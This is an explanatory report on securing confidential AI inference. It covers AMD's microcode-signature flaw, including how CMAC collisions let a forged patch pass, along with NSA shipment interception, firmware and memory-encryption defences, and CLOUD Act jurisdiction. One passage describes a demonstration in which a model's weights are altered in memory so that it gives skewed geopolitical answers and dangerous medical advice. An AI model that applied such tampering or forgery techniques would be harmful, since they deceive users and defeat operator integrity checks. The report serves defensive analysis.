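AMD signs a short hash of the patch rather than the whole patch. The processor also uses a hash to confirm that the public key for checking the signature is AMD's own. Both uses are safe only if nobody can find a second input with the same hash. AMD had used AES-CMAC for both, but that function was designed to let two parties who share a secret key detect changes to their messages. It does not prevent someone who knows the key from finding a second input with the same hash.

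CMAC works through the data in blocks of 16 bytes and mixes each block Mᵢ with the result so far:

Cᵢ = E(K, Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Mᵢ)

Here E is AES encryption, K is the key, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. (The last block gets a small extra step.) Suppose the genuine patch gives the value C\* at some point, while the attacker's altered patch has reached C′ one block earlier. The attacker then sets the next block to

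M = D(K, C\*) ⊕ C′

where D is AES decryption. When the processor combines C′ with M, the two copies of C′ cancel, and the encryption gives exactly C\*. If the rest of the patch is unchanged, the final hash is the genuine one and AMD's old signature fits the altered patch.

Every chip must contain the key K to check patches, so a leak from one chip would expose every other chip that uses the same key. The researchers found that an old Zen 1 processor used the example key printed in a NIST publication, and that AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4. They could also forge public keys with the same hash as AMD's, according to Google's explanation, quoted in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025).

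The attack requires administrator privileges on the host but no physical access, so a cloud operator could carry it out, even though SEV-SNP is meant to protect against the operator. Google published a test patch that made RDRAND, the processor's instruction for random numbers, always return 4. The patch also marked the number as invalid so that correctly written software would reject it. A real attacker would leave out the mark, and a confidential VM that relied on the instruction could then generate predictable keys.

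AMD rated the flaw high severity, 7.2 out of 10, and acknowledged that malicious microcode could destroy the confidentiality and integrity of a VM under SEV-SNP. AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a custom secure hash. A second update, to the security processor, ensures the new check is in place before the main cores can load a forged patch.

A client can check remotely whether a server has the fix, because AMD's attestation report includes firmware versions. It should refuse a Milan server with an SNP version below 0x18, or a server with the next-generation Genoa chip and an SNP version below 0x17. On Milan, though, someone who has extracted the chip's root secret can forge the version number.

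### A repair that depends on the server makers

AMD could not deliver the fix to every machine itself. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a complete fix needs a new BIOS (the motherboard's startup firmware) from each server maker, not just an operating-system update.

Google told AMD about the flaw on 25 September 2024. AMD sent fixes for the main server chips to manufacturers in mid-December, and the two companies disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025. Google's advisory, which Solar Designer reproduced that month, attributed the delay in releasing full details to the "deep supply chain". News of the flaw had already leaked in January, when ASUS mentioned the fix on a support page for one of its motherboards.

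In April 2025, AMD added its newest generation, Zen 5, to the list of products affected by the flaw. The server maker MiTAC Computing, in its *Security Center*, dates its own notice to 10 June 2025, almost six months after AMD's first fixes. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes loading home-made microcode on unpatched chips to study how they work. The research is useful, and it is also a reminder that such chips remain easy to find.

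Companies further along the chain often cannot inspect what they pass on. Red Hat states in *CVE-2024-56161* that it has "very limited to no visibility" into the compiled firmware that other vendors supply. It says that in most cases it merely releases these files to its customers.

### Interception in transit

The best evidence of tampering during shipping comes from documents the US National Security Agency (NSA) never meant to publish. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, describes how the agency intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to its targets and redirected them to a secret location. Staff there installed "beacon implants", repacked the equipment and sent it on to the customer.

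In one example from a later briefing, analysts found plans for a classified internet-telephone network and tracked an order of equipment for it, and a joint team abroad then intercepted the shipment (NSA, 2013). The NSA's leaked catalogue, *ANT Product Data*, includes an implant called DEITYBOUNCE for several models of Dell PowerEdge server. The implant hid in the BIOS and ran while the operating system loaded, and the agency could install it remotely or by intercepting the server.

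Other files suggest that this work was organised. The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) reports on a programme called TAREX, whose tasks included "supply chain-enabling" and "hardware implant-enabling". American officials also worried that the United States could be a target. In a classified 2011 strategy quoted by The Intercept (2019), the Pentagon warned that reliance on foreign factories let adversaries tamper with equipment at every point from design to disposal.

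These documents are strong evidence that a capable state can open a shipment and send it on without the buyer noticing. But they are more than a decade old, and none of the cases involves an AI server or a TEE. DEITYBOUNCE changed firmware, and modern startup checks might catch that change. An interposer fitted during the same interception would be harder to detect.

### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had got subcontractors in China to add a tiny spy chip to motherboards during assembly. The boards were made for the American server company Supermicro, and Bloomberg said they had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. It relied on unnamed sources, including current and former officials.

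Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon. Supermicro hired an outside firm to test its boards, and the firm found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second story in 2021, but it has never produced one of the boards.

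The story remains unproven, and the lack of a physical example is strong evidence against it, since 30 companies would have had boards to examine. The method is still plausible, because a chip wired to the BMC could alter firmware as the server starts, and server buyers rarely compare every component with the original drawings. Apple addresses this risk by taking images of its servers' components.

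### What Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published a study of what an attacker could do to an AI model through the infrastructure it runs on. NVIDIA took part in the study, according to Eclypsium's own announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026).

The demonstrations altered a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its answers, after the server had loaded them into memory. In one, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026). Two outside hardware specialists endorsed the findings.

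The attack works because a program with enough privileges can change the copy of a model in memory, even after the operator has carefully checked the model's files and loaded them. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the study's term for this, an "integrity gap" between the model the operator checked and the one producing answers. Researchers at the University of Toronto cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping just one bit in a GPU's memory, according to Osborne's *AI's hidden attack surface* (2026).

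A quote has the same gap, since its measurements mostly record what the confidential VM loaded, not what happened to it later. The easiest route of attack is through the host's operating system and drivers, according to Geller (2026) in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*. Confidential computing should block that route, because a TEE is designed to keep both out of the model's memory. NVIDIA made a similar point in its reply, saying that strong memory protection stops such attacks. The remaining attacks come from firmware inside the TEE's boundary, such as the GPU's, or from hardware that can write to memory.

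Both partners have a commercial interest in server security. Eclypsium's main product checks servers for this sort of tampering, and the company joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups in December 2025, according to Eclypsium (2025). NVIDIA announced its own security platform around the time of the study. The demonstrations are useful evidence that altered weights can produce dangerous and believable answers, but much weaker evidence of how often an attacker could get the access these attacks require.

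### Checks on firmware and parts

Google's *Titan* is a security chip on the motherboard, between the processor and the memory that stores its startup firmware. It keeps the server from starting until it has checked the firmware's signature. It also has its own key, which identifies the machine in Google's records. Titan should detect an implant like DEITYBOUNCE even if the processor's maker is dishonest. A remote user benefits only if Google passes on Titan's evidence, as it does for Apple.

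A separate chip leaves wires on the motherboard that somebody could tamper with. *Caliptra*, a design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed together, avoids this by building the same function into the processor or GPU. It measures the first firmware the chip loads and signs the result. The design is public, so outsiders can check it for mistakes like AMD's use of CMAC, but they cannot confirm that a manufactured chip matches it.

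Titan and Caliptra mostly concern how a chip starts. A server also contains network cards, storage drives and other parts with their own firmware. *SPDM* (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard, lets one component request a certificate and a signed firmware measurement from another. *Why Hardware-Attested Credentials for AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of NVIDIA's BlueField network cards, which use SPDM to prove their identity and report their firmware. This exposes a counterfeit card that lacks the manufacturer's key, or a genuine card with altered firmware.

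A *platform certificate* is a list of a server's components, usually with model and serial numbers, that the server maker signs and ties to the server's TPM. When the server arrives, the buyer's software compares the list with the parts it finds. This should reveal a part swapped during shipping, unless the new part reports a false serial number. After a repair, someone has to sign an amended list, and the buyer then has to trust that person too.

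All these methods produce measurements, which are useful only to someone who knows the correct values. The blog Unmitigated Risk attributes the limited success of TPMs to the lack of a system for distributing those values at scale, and says that few vendors publish theirs even now. It cites a survey by the market researcher IDC in which 84% of respondents named checking attestation as their main difficulty.

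Outside review is meant to catch firmware that is correctly signed but unsafe. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, has a programme in which approved laboratories examine a vendor's firmware and sign a short report that includes the firmware's hash. A buyer can then use the hash to check whether a server runs the reviewed version.

But reviewers miss flaws. In December 2026 Google and Anthropic announced that their AI models had independently found a critical flaw that had gone unnoticed for 18 years in UEFI, the standard startup firmware. An attacker could use it to bypass Secure Boot, which checks that only approved software starts, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). AI may make such reviews much more thorough, but attackers can use similar models to search the same firmware.

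### Why a passive interposer escapes them

Suppose someone fits a passive interposer of the kind used in TEE.fail while the server is in transit. Titan checks the startup firmware and Caliptra measures the processor's firmware, but the interposer changes neither. It has no firmware, certificate or address of its own, so it cannot respond to SPDM queries and there is no code for a firmware reviewer to inspect. It also passes through the memory modules' serial numbers, so they still match the platform certificate.

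These defences all examine data, so they miss a device that only listens without changing any data. To find it, someone has to look inside the server, compare it with an earlier image or notice a broken seal. Electrical tests might also detect the extra wiring, but an ordinary quote has no field for the result.

### Repairs, resale and old keys

Repairs are the least visible part of a server's life. Cloud companies describe their guards and cameras in some detail, but outsiders generally can't find out who replaces a faulty memory module, whether that person works for the cloud company or a contractor, or whether a second person inspects the machine before it goes back into use. Apple's published audits don't give users the repair history of the machine that handles their request.

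The origin of spare parts is also unknown. Osborne reports that counterfeit chips have entered distribution channels, and shortages could make this worse by pushing operators towards unfamiliar dealers. Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report warning that China might delay deliveries of components needed to repair data centres. It gives the examples of generators and electrical transformers, which don't handle prompts, but the same pressure would apply to memory and network cards.

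When an operator retires a server, the processor's attestation keys normally still work. Some server makers lock AMD processors to their own firmware. This makes the chips harder to reuse, but a buyer can get round it by buying a matching motherboard. The operator could instead ask the chip maker to revoke the keys, but that would lower the processor's resale price because the next owner couldn't use it for confidential computing.

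Revocation has also been slow or impossible. NCC Group's review of WhatsApp found that AMD has no way to revoke a single chip's certificate. According to Unmitigated Risk, Intel's system has left vulnerable machines marked as trusted for months after researchers disclosed the flaws. The fleet list is therefore the more reliable protection. Outsiders can sometimes see that an entry has been removed from the list, but not whether the chip was destroyed or sold, or how long it had been out of the building before the removal.

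## Could servers be built to resist whoever holds them?

Servers could be built to partly resist whoever holds them, and Intel has done it before. Its early SGX processors encrypted memory in a way that would have defeated both the dictionaries used in TEE.fail and the replayed data used in Battering RAM, but this worked only for small programs. The table compares that method with three other hardware defences.

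| Defence | Stops | Leaves open | In AI servers today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory encryption with counters and an integrity tree | Interposers that compare or replay ciphertexts | Watching which addresses a program uses; attacks on the chip itself | Research only |
| Memory inside the chip's package | Interposers on that memory | Tapping the links between chips; opening the package in a laboratory | Yes, on NVIDIA's H100 |
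| Enclosure that erases keys when opened | Attaching equipment inside the case | Software attacks; tampering before someone seals the case | Apple has a tamper switch; full enclosures are proposals |
| Key derived from a chip's irregularities | Reading a stored key out of the chip | Watching the key in use | Research only |

### Counters and integrity trees

Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, describes Intel's early design. The processor keeps a version number for each 64-byte block of protected memory and changes it at every write:

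ciphertext = data ⊕ AES(key, address ‖ version)

Writing the same data twice to the same address therefore gives two unrelated ciphertexts.

To detect tampering, the processor also stores a 56-bit tag. It uses another secret key to compute the tag from the ciphertext, the address and the version. An attacker who alters the data has to guess the new tag, and a wrong guess halts the machine, which restarts with new keys. Gueron estimates that even an automated attacker would need about two million years on average to guess correctly.

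The tag does not stop replay, because the versions are also in ordinary memory. An attacker can put back an old block with its old tag and version, and all three will match. Gueron explains how this would undermine attestation. The attacker loads a forged program and records its encrypted memory, then loads the genuine program and lets the processor measure it. If the attacker then restores the recording, the processor runs the forged program while reporting the identity of the genuine one.

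An *integrity tree* prevents this. The processor groups the versions in eights and gives each group its own tag, which depends on a counter one level up. It groups those counters in eights as well, and so on up to the top level, which is inside the processor. Every write changes one counter at each level. To replay a block, the attacker would have to restore every counter above it, including the one inside the processor, which they can't reach.

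The tree hides the data but not how a program uses memory, so TDXRay's method of following a program through memory would still work. Voltage glitching would also work, because it targets the chip itself.

### Why servers lost the tree

Reading one block with a full check took six memory accesses instead of one. The processor kept recently used counters in a small cache, which often reduced this to two. Gueron measured slowdowns of 2.2% to 14% on a Go-playing program with ten inputs, with an average of 5.5%.

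That program fitted into protected memory, which was only 96 MB. (The versions, tags and tree took up most of the other 32 MB that the processor set aside.) Programs that didn't fit had to swap data in and out, and *Toleo* (Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy, 2024) cites studies in which some ran five times slower.

Each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, so going from 96 MB to 1 TB takes five more levels, and a full check has to read all of them. Dong and colleagues put the extra accesses at up to 7 for 128 MB and 13 for 28 TB. Caching catches only 60 to 70% of lookups.

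Intel's engineers decided that this was too much for servers. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that removing the tree leaves only a small delay on each access.

Intel has not reversed that decision. Intel (2026) lists no protection against physical replay in either of TDX's two modes, and only partial confidentiality against physical attackers. The optional integrity mode stores a tag of about 28 bits in memory meant for error correction. This adds no memory traffic but leaves less room for correcting errors. For secrets that take few possible values, Intel suggests that programmers mix in a random value that changes with every write. This takes extra storage and helps developers who know exactly which data an observer would want. Intel adds that future chips may support more encryption modes,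 but doesn't describe any.

### Is it still too expensive?

Today's memory encryption also slows programs down. In *Counter-light Memory Encryption*, Wang, Kotra and colleagues (2024) measured an Intel server processor and found that encryption without counters added 10 nanoseconds to each memory access. Programs that jump around in memory ran 9% slower on average. Without counters, the processor can't start decrypting until the data arrives, whereas with them it can often do most of the work in advance.

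Several research designs try to reduce the overhead of counters. Toleo, by Dong and colleagues, keeps the version numbers in a separate trusted memory device, so it needs no tree. A device with 168 GB could protect 28 TB, and replay protection would slow programs by about 2% on top of the slowdown from encryption and tags. *SecScale* (2024) lets the processor start using data before the check finishes, and reports running 10% faster than the nearest alternative. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) protects against replay with secret sharing, a way of splitting data into pieces, and reports a 10% slowdown compared with the encryption that servers use now.

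A more modest design may be easier to adopt. Peters, Alich and colleagues (2026), in *Counters and Nonces for Mitigating Ciphertext Side Channels*, store a small random value or counter in the error-correction memory, where the processor can fetch it along with the data. This would make ciphertexts vary, removing what WireTap and TEE.fail depend on. They report an overall slowdown of about 2%. They don't claim that the design stops replay, so an attacker with an active interposer might still succeed.

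These figures come from research designs, and a finished chip could do worse. But AI inference should be one of the easier cases. The GPU does most of the computation in its own memory, while the main processor mostly handles text, encryption and attestation. Slower main memory would therefore probably delay an answer very little.

The same choice arises for accelerators that keep a model in memory outside the chip. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) notes that tags alone permit replay and that trees add memory accesses. Toleo saves space because neighbouring blocks tend to have the same version number. A server writes a model's weights once and then reads them for every token, so one version number could cover a very large area of memory.

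### Memory inside the package

According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a confidential VM using NVIDIA's H100 instead encrypts its data and places it in a shared area of main memory. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it internally. The GPU's working memory is stacks of chips in the same package as the processor, and Dong and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to tap the connections between the two without damaging the device.

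This stops an interposer like TEE.fail's from reading the GPU's memory. It doesn't protect the H100's unencrypted links to other GPUs, and it doesn't help a client that has received a false attestation quote from the server's main processor.

Putting all of a server's memory into such packages would cost too much, according to Dong and colleagues. But attestation keys need very little space. If Intel kept its signing programs' secrets on the chip, as AMD does with its attestation key, an attacker holding the server could no longer use an interposer to steal the keys that certify quotes. The attacker could still target prompts and application keys in main memory.

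### Enclosures that erase their keys

Banks keep their most valuable keys in *hardware security modules* (HSMs). The strongest HSMs have a fine conducting mesh around the circuit board and sensors for temperature and voltage. If someone drills through the mesh, a battery-powered circuit erases the keys, even when the module is unplugged. By contrast, the numbered seals that auditors recommended for WhatsApp's servers only show afterwards that someone has opened a server.

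An enclosure of this kind around a whole server would stop a technician from fitting an interposer, but it wouldn't protect against a malicious hypervisor or a manufacturer that installed an interposer before closing the enclosure.

Heat and repairs make a tamper-resistant enclosure hard to build for AI servers. A hardware security module (HSM) is small and runs fairly cool, but a single H100 GPU can draw 700 watts, so air or coolant has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. Technicians also need to open the case to replace faulty parts, which erases the server's keys. Someone then has to inspect the server and issue new keys, and the client has to trust that person.

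FlexHEG, a 2025 proposal for enforcing rules on the use of AI chips, would put accelerators in tamper-protected enclosures. Apple's tamper switch may be a simpler version of this idea.

### Keys that the chip does not store

A *physical unclonable function* (PUF) measures the tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip unique and turns them into a secret key. The chip regenerates the key when it needs it, so there is no stored copy to read while the power is off. *Memory Integrity Checking in AEGIS and Intel SGX* (2017), a set of University of Connecticut lecture slides, covers an early secure processor built on this idea.

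A physically unclonable function (PUF) would remove targets like the fuses from which researchers read secrets in AMD's Milan chips. It could also reduce reliance on the chip maker. Johnson and colleagues write that Intel keeps a copy of each processor's provisioning root key and uses it to derive the key that Intel certifies. A chip with a PUF could create its own key pair and give the manufacturer only the public half.

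But TEE.fail recovered keys by watching programs use them. A key from a PUF is just as exposed if the program that signs with it uses badly encrypted memory.

The Trustless TEE Initiative aims to combine these defences in open hardware. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, its projects include a four-year programme to build a PUF-based signing chip and a way to inspect finished chips without destroying them. A chip that signs messages is much simpler than one that runs a language model, and a complete new TEE still needs a feasibility study. All of this is years away, according to the essay.

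### Doing without a single trusted machine

In *multi-party computation* (MPC), several operators work on a prompt that none of them can read. Suppose the client turns the prompt into numbers x, picks random numbers a, and calculates b = x − a. It sends a to one operator and b to another. Either share alone looks random. If W is a table of the model's weights, then

W·x = W·a + W·b

so each operator can do its part of the multiplication separately. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so that the shares reveal nothing about size.) Other steps, such as comparing two numbers, require the operators to exchange messages, and a language model has many such steps in every layer.

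An attacker with an interposer at one operator learns nothing useful without also reaching a second operator, ideally one with different owners and different chips. Extra operators therefore improve secrecy instead of weakening it, though the essay notes that they add delay and network traffic.

That overhead is very high for language models. In 2023 a three-server system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a small model by today's standards. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours.

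*Fully homomorphic encryption* (FHE) needs only one server. The client encrypts the prompt and keeps the key. The server computes on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted answer. Physical access to the server reveals nothing about the prompt, though a dishonest operator could still return a wrong answer. A 2024 system called THOR took ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model with about 110 million parameters that analyses text rather than writing it.

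Newer systems are faster, but in 2026 OpenPcc's paper still described the overheads as impractical for large language models. Splitting up small secrets is already practical for operators. If a service's master key existed only as shares at several companies, stealing one server's share would not expose the whole service. The prompt would still have to be readable inside one machine while the model processed it.

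### Should the owner be in the threat model?

AMD and Intel rely on the data centre's physical security to prevent interposer attacks. Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

Intel's papers give the objection some support. In 2016 Gueron assumed an attacker who could read and change memory, and wrote that SGX trusted only the inside of the processor. Johnson and colleagues write that companies hosting other people's workloads would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us", but the design they describe removes the protection against physical tampering and replay.

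The case for relying on guards is mainly practical. Large clouds have them anyway, most attackers are far away, and no memory encryption will stop a laboratory that can take a chip apart. The essay's writer hopes for hardware that needs no guards, but calls a data centre's physical security the most practical basis available now. One reader replied that this amounted to saying TEEs don't work and everyone should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The writer answered that today's TEEs fail when the attacker has the machine, so the consistent response is to keep attackers away from it.

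That is sound advice for choosing a service in 2026. The alternatives that already run on strangers' computers are weaker. Darkbloom, a project by Eigen Labs, runs AI models on privately owned Macs. According to the essay, it relies on the operating system to keep the owner out and has no hardware memory encryption.

That argument is weaker when applied to what chip makers should build next, because the guards work for the operator. If a change that reduces performance by about 2% would stop a $1,000 attack, as Peters and colleagues' results suggest, chip makers can no longer dismiss it simply as too slow. The change would require new processors, and old ones would keep producing valid quotes for years, so a client would benefit only if it refused quotes from the old processors.

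## Whose law reaches the data, and does the server's location decide it?

A state can demand data on territorial or company-based grounds. If the server is on the state's soil, police with a warrant can search the data centre and take the machine, and the guards have to let them in. If the company that controls the data is subject to the state's courts, those courts can order it to produce the data wherever the server is.

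In a search, officers take hardware, while under an order the company gives them whatever it can retrieve. The difference matters a great deal in confidential inference but hardly at all on an ordinary cloud, where the company can read everything on its machines.

### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a federal judge in New York issued a warrant in a drug investigation for the contents of a Microsoft email account. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to fetch the messages from its data centre in Dublin. The warrant relied on the Stored Communications Act of 1986. That law lets US courts make technology companies disclose customers' messages when there is probable cause to believe the messages contain evidence of a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

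The two sides disagreed about where the search would happen. The government said that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails and hand them over without leaving the United States, so nothing would take place abroad. Microsoft said that copying messages from a server in Dublin was a seizure in Dublin, and that the government should ask Ireland for help under a treaty. In 2016 an appeals court agreed with Microsoft, because Congress had not written the 1986 law to apply abroad.

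Under the ruling, the data's location decided whether a US warrant could reach it. Microsoft chose a data centre based on the country users entered when they signed up, and it didn't check their answers, so a suspect could put their emails out of reach by entering another country. Google's systems moved files between countries automatically, so a file's location on the day of a warrant could be a matter of chance.

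The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress changed the law before the Court ruled. The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act took effect on 23 March, and on 17 April the Court held that the new law had made the case moot.

### "Possession, custody, or control"

Under the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2018), a provider must now disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. "Custody" here refers to the data, not to physical control of a machine.

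The Act doesn't define the phrase, as *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out. US courts have long used it in disputes over evidence, but some ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the material, while others ask whether it could obtain it in practice.

Foreign companies can also fall under the Act. Global Data Review (2019) explains that if a European provider has a US subsidiary, US courts can order the subsidiary to produce any data it controls, which can include data held by its European parent. A provider without a subsidiary may also fall under US jurisdiction if it does enough business in the US, but only in cases that arise from that business.

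A provider can fight an order as it could any other warrant, for instance because it is too broad. The CLOUD Act added a special ground. Within 14 days, the provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order if it reasonably believes two things:

- the customer is not a US person and doesn't live in the United States;
- disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government".

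The court then weighs both countries' interests, the customer's links to the United States, and whether investigators could get the evidence another way. But a government qualifies only if it has signed a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the Act. The United Kingdom and Australia were the first to sign, and the EU has been negotiating an agreement since 2019. Without one, the provider has to rely on *comity*, an older and less predictable principle by which courts take another country's laws into account.

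European law can conflict with a US order for data. Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, recognises a foreign court's order to transfer personal data only if it is based on an international agreement. A provider could therefore risk a European fine by obeying a US order and a US penalty by refusing. European governments accept company-based jurisdiction in principle, though. The EU's 2023 e-evidence regulation lets authorities order data from providers that serve EU customers, wherever those providers store it.

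### What must a company without the key hand over?

Suppose a US company runs a confidential chatbot and receives a warrant for one customer's conversations. It has to hand over the records it can read, such as the customer's name, payments, connection times and internet addresses. If it stores the chat history encrypted under a key that only the customer's device has, it has to hand over the ciphertext but cannot decrypt it. It cannot hand over prompts that the confidential VM has processed and erased.

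The US Department of Justice describes the CLOUD Act as neutral on encryption and says it creates no new power to make companies decrypt data. What investigators can read therefore depends on who holds the key. If the service saves conversations under a key that its own staff can release, the company controls the readable text and must produce it, even though a TEE processed the conversations.

Ciphertext can also become readable later if someone extracts the key. Using a new key pair for each connection, as WhatsApp's service does, limits how much ciphertext one extracted key can decrypt.

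A prosecutor might argue that the provider controls the prompts inside the TEE, since it writes the software and could approve a version that saves them. This argument has some force in courts that judge control by practical ability. But new software could save only future prompts, whereas a warrant for stored communications covers what already exists. US law sets separate, stricter conditions for intercepting future messages. The provider seems to have the better argument, though it is uncertain how a court would rule on a TEE.

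An order to approve doctored software or attach an interposer needs a different legal basis from an order for existing data, because it requires a company to create access it doesn't have rather than retrieve something it has. The next section covers that basis.

### What Microsoft told the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement heard Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector. The Senate's *Convocation* (2025) lists both as witnesses.

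According to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*, Carniaux said he could not guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's explicit authorisation, but added that this had never happened. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* also quotes Microsoft's representatives as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

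ActuIA calls Carniaux's testimony a confirmation that undermines France's digital sovereignty. He described a duty that has applied to every US provider since 2018, and he didn't say that Microsoft had handed over any French data. His testimony confirms that storing data in a European data centre does not protect it from a valid US order. If Microsoft held only ciphertext, that is all it could hand over under the same duty.

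French politicians have kept asking about this, and in May 2026 a National Assembly inquiry into digital dependence heard from Microsoft France's president and representatives of other US technology companies, according to the Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026).

### Sovereign clouds and the certification dispute

Three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), and EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Cloud providers sell "sovereign cloud" services to reassure European customers, but the term covers very different arrangements.

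Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud keeps servers and staff in the EU under a separate European company. Amazon owns that company, so a US court could order Amazon to produce any data it controls. S3NS belongs to the French defence company Thales and runs Google's software in France. A US order would be much harder to enforce against S3NS, but it still needs Google's updates. Other services have European owners and mostly European or open-source software.

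EU governments argued for years about whether the highest level of the planned European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS) should require immunity from foreign law. France wanted this requirement, which is part of its national label, SecNumCloud. The Netherlands and other countries objected that it would shut out the largest suppliers, and a 2024 draft dropped it.

In June 2026 the European Commission said that the EU had still not adopted the EUCS and that work on it would resume. The Commission now considers certification suited to technical security but not to sovereignty concerns, which it has moved to the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The Act would divide cloud services bought by public bodies into four levels. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria.

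| Level | Location | Can a non-EU company control the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Servers and data in the EU, unless the buyer requires otherwise | Yes, with a condition about reporting software flaws to its home government |
| 2 | Servers and staff in the EU; data too, unless the buyer requires otherwise | Yes, if safeguards prevent foreign access and disruption |
| 3 | As level 2, and staff must be EU citizens | Only if the Commission has approved its home country |
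| 4 | Servers and staff in the EU; sensitive data may never leave | No |

The rules on location change little from one level to the next, but the rules on control become much stricter. An auditor would ask for a list of shareholders because, as the legal-technology site ComplexDiscovery explains, where data sits depends on infrastructure, but "who decides is a fact about shareholders, boards and voting thresholds". For levels 2 to 4, auditors would trace the ownership of anyone with at least 5% of the capital or votes.

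To check location, auditors would collect street addresses, leases, delivery notes, asset registers and records of who entered the building. These documents give an exact address, but they come from the provider and may be out of date by the time a client relies on them. The Commission's list doesn't include attestation, although auditors may ask for other evidence. A signed report from the cloud operator identifying the machine would also be useful.

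Warso and Irion (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the plan is too weak. About 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, and level 2 would leave room for the US companies' sovereign clouds. They also object that the criteria leave out dependence on foreign hardware, so even a level 4 service could run on Intel or AMD processors, with a US company as its root of trust.

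ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, makes the opposite complaint, that complete insulation from the outside world is unrealistic for the most important cloud and AI services. The Commission estimates that only about 10% of public-sector uses need the highest levels, but ICLE expects that share to grow and the pressure to spread to private buyers.

The Act is still a proposal. In November 2026, members of the European Parliament argued that it should give Europe more control over essential technology, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that other interested parties, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

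### Does encryption make the operator's nationality irrelevant?

Supporters of confidential computing sometimes argue that if a US cloud operator cannot read a European customer's data, a US court cannot get readable data from the operator, so the customer can choose the best cloud regardless of who owns it. This argument is strong against an ordinary warrant for stored data.

Confidential computing offers weaker protection against a state that wants data the operator does not already have, because an administrator acting on a government's orders could carry out the kind of targeted attack that worries ANSSI.

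Encryption also can't keep a service running. A government could order the operator to cut off a customer, perhaps under sanctions, without reading any prompts. For this reason, the Commission's criteria treat disruption as a separate risk. Even with encryption, the operator's own records can show when the service was busy and which addresses connected to it.

Under the draft annexes, auditors of a foreign-controlled provider should look for evidence that it is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for customer data, "including encrypted data". Read literally, this means the provider must be unable to hand over even ciphertext. A confidential VM does not meet that test, because the operator can still copy encrypted disks and network traffic. A more generous reading is that the provider must be unable to give anyone *readable* access.

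Either way, the provider should also show that it will tell the public body about each request and confirm that it refused. A US company cannot safely promise this, because a US court can enforce a valid warrant and forbid the company from telling the customer.

### A French hospital and a server in Frankfurt

Suppose a French hospital uses a confidential chatbot to summarise medical records. The chatbot's American provider rents confidential VMs from a US cloud operator, whose German subsidiary runs the data centre in Frankfurt. Neither the provider nor the operator holds a key to the prompts, and the service erases them after answering. US prosecutors are investigating one of the patients.

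**The United States** has a company-based claim on the service provider and the operator because both are US companies. The service provider must produce the hospital's account records and any connection logs. The operator must produce its rental records and any encrypted disks it controls. Neither has a readable prompt to give. US agents cannot search the Frankfurt building, so they would have to ask Germany for help. They have no direct claim on the hospital unless it does business in the United States, but they can ask France for the patient's file.

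**Germany** can claim jurisdiction over the server because it is in Germany, and over the operator's subsidiary because it is a German company. Its police could seize the machine, but unplugging it would erase the keys in its memory and leave the police with encrypted disks. To read prompts, they would have to attack the server while it was running.

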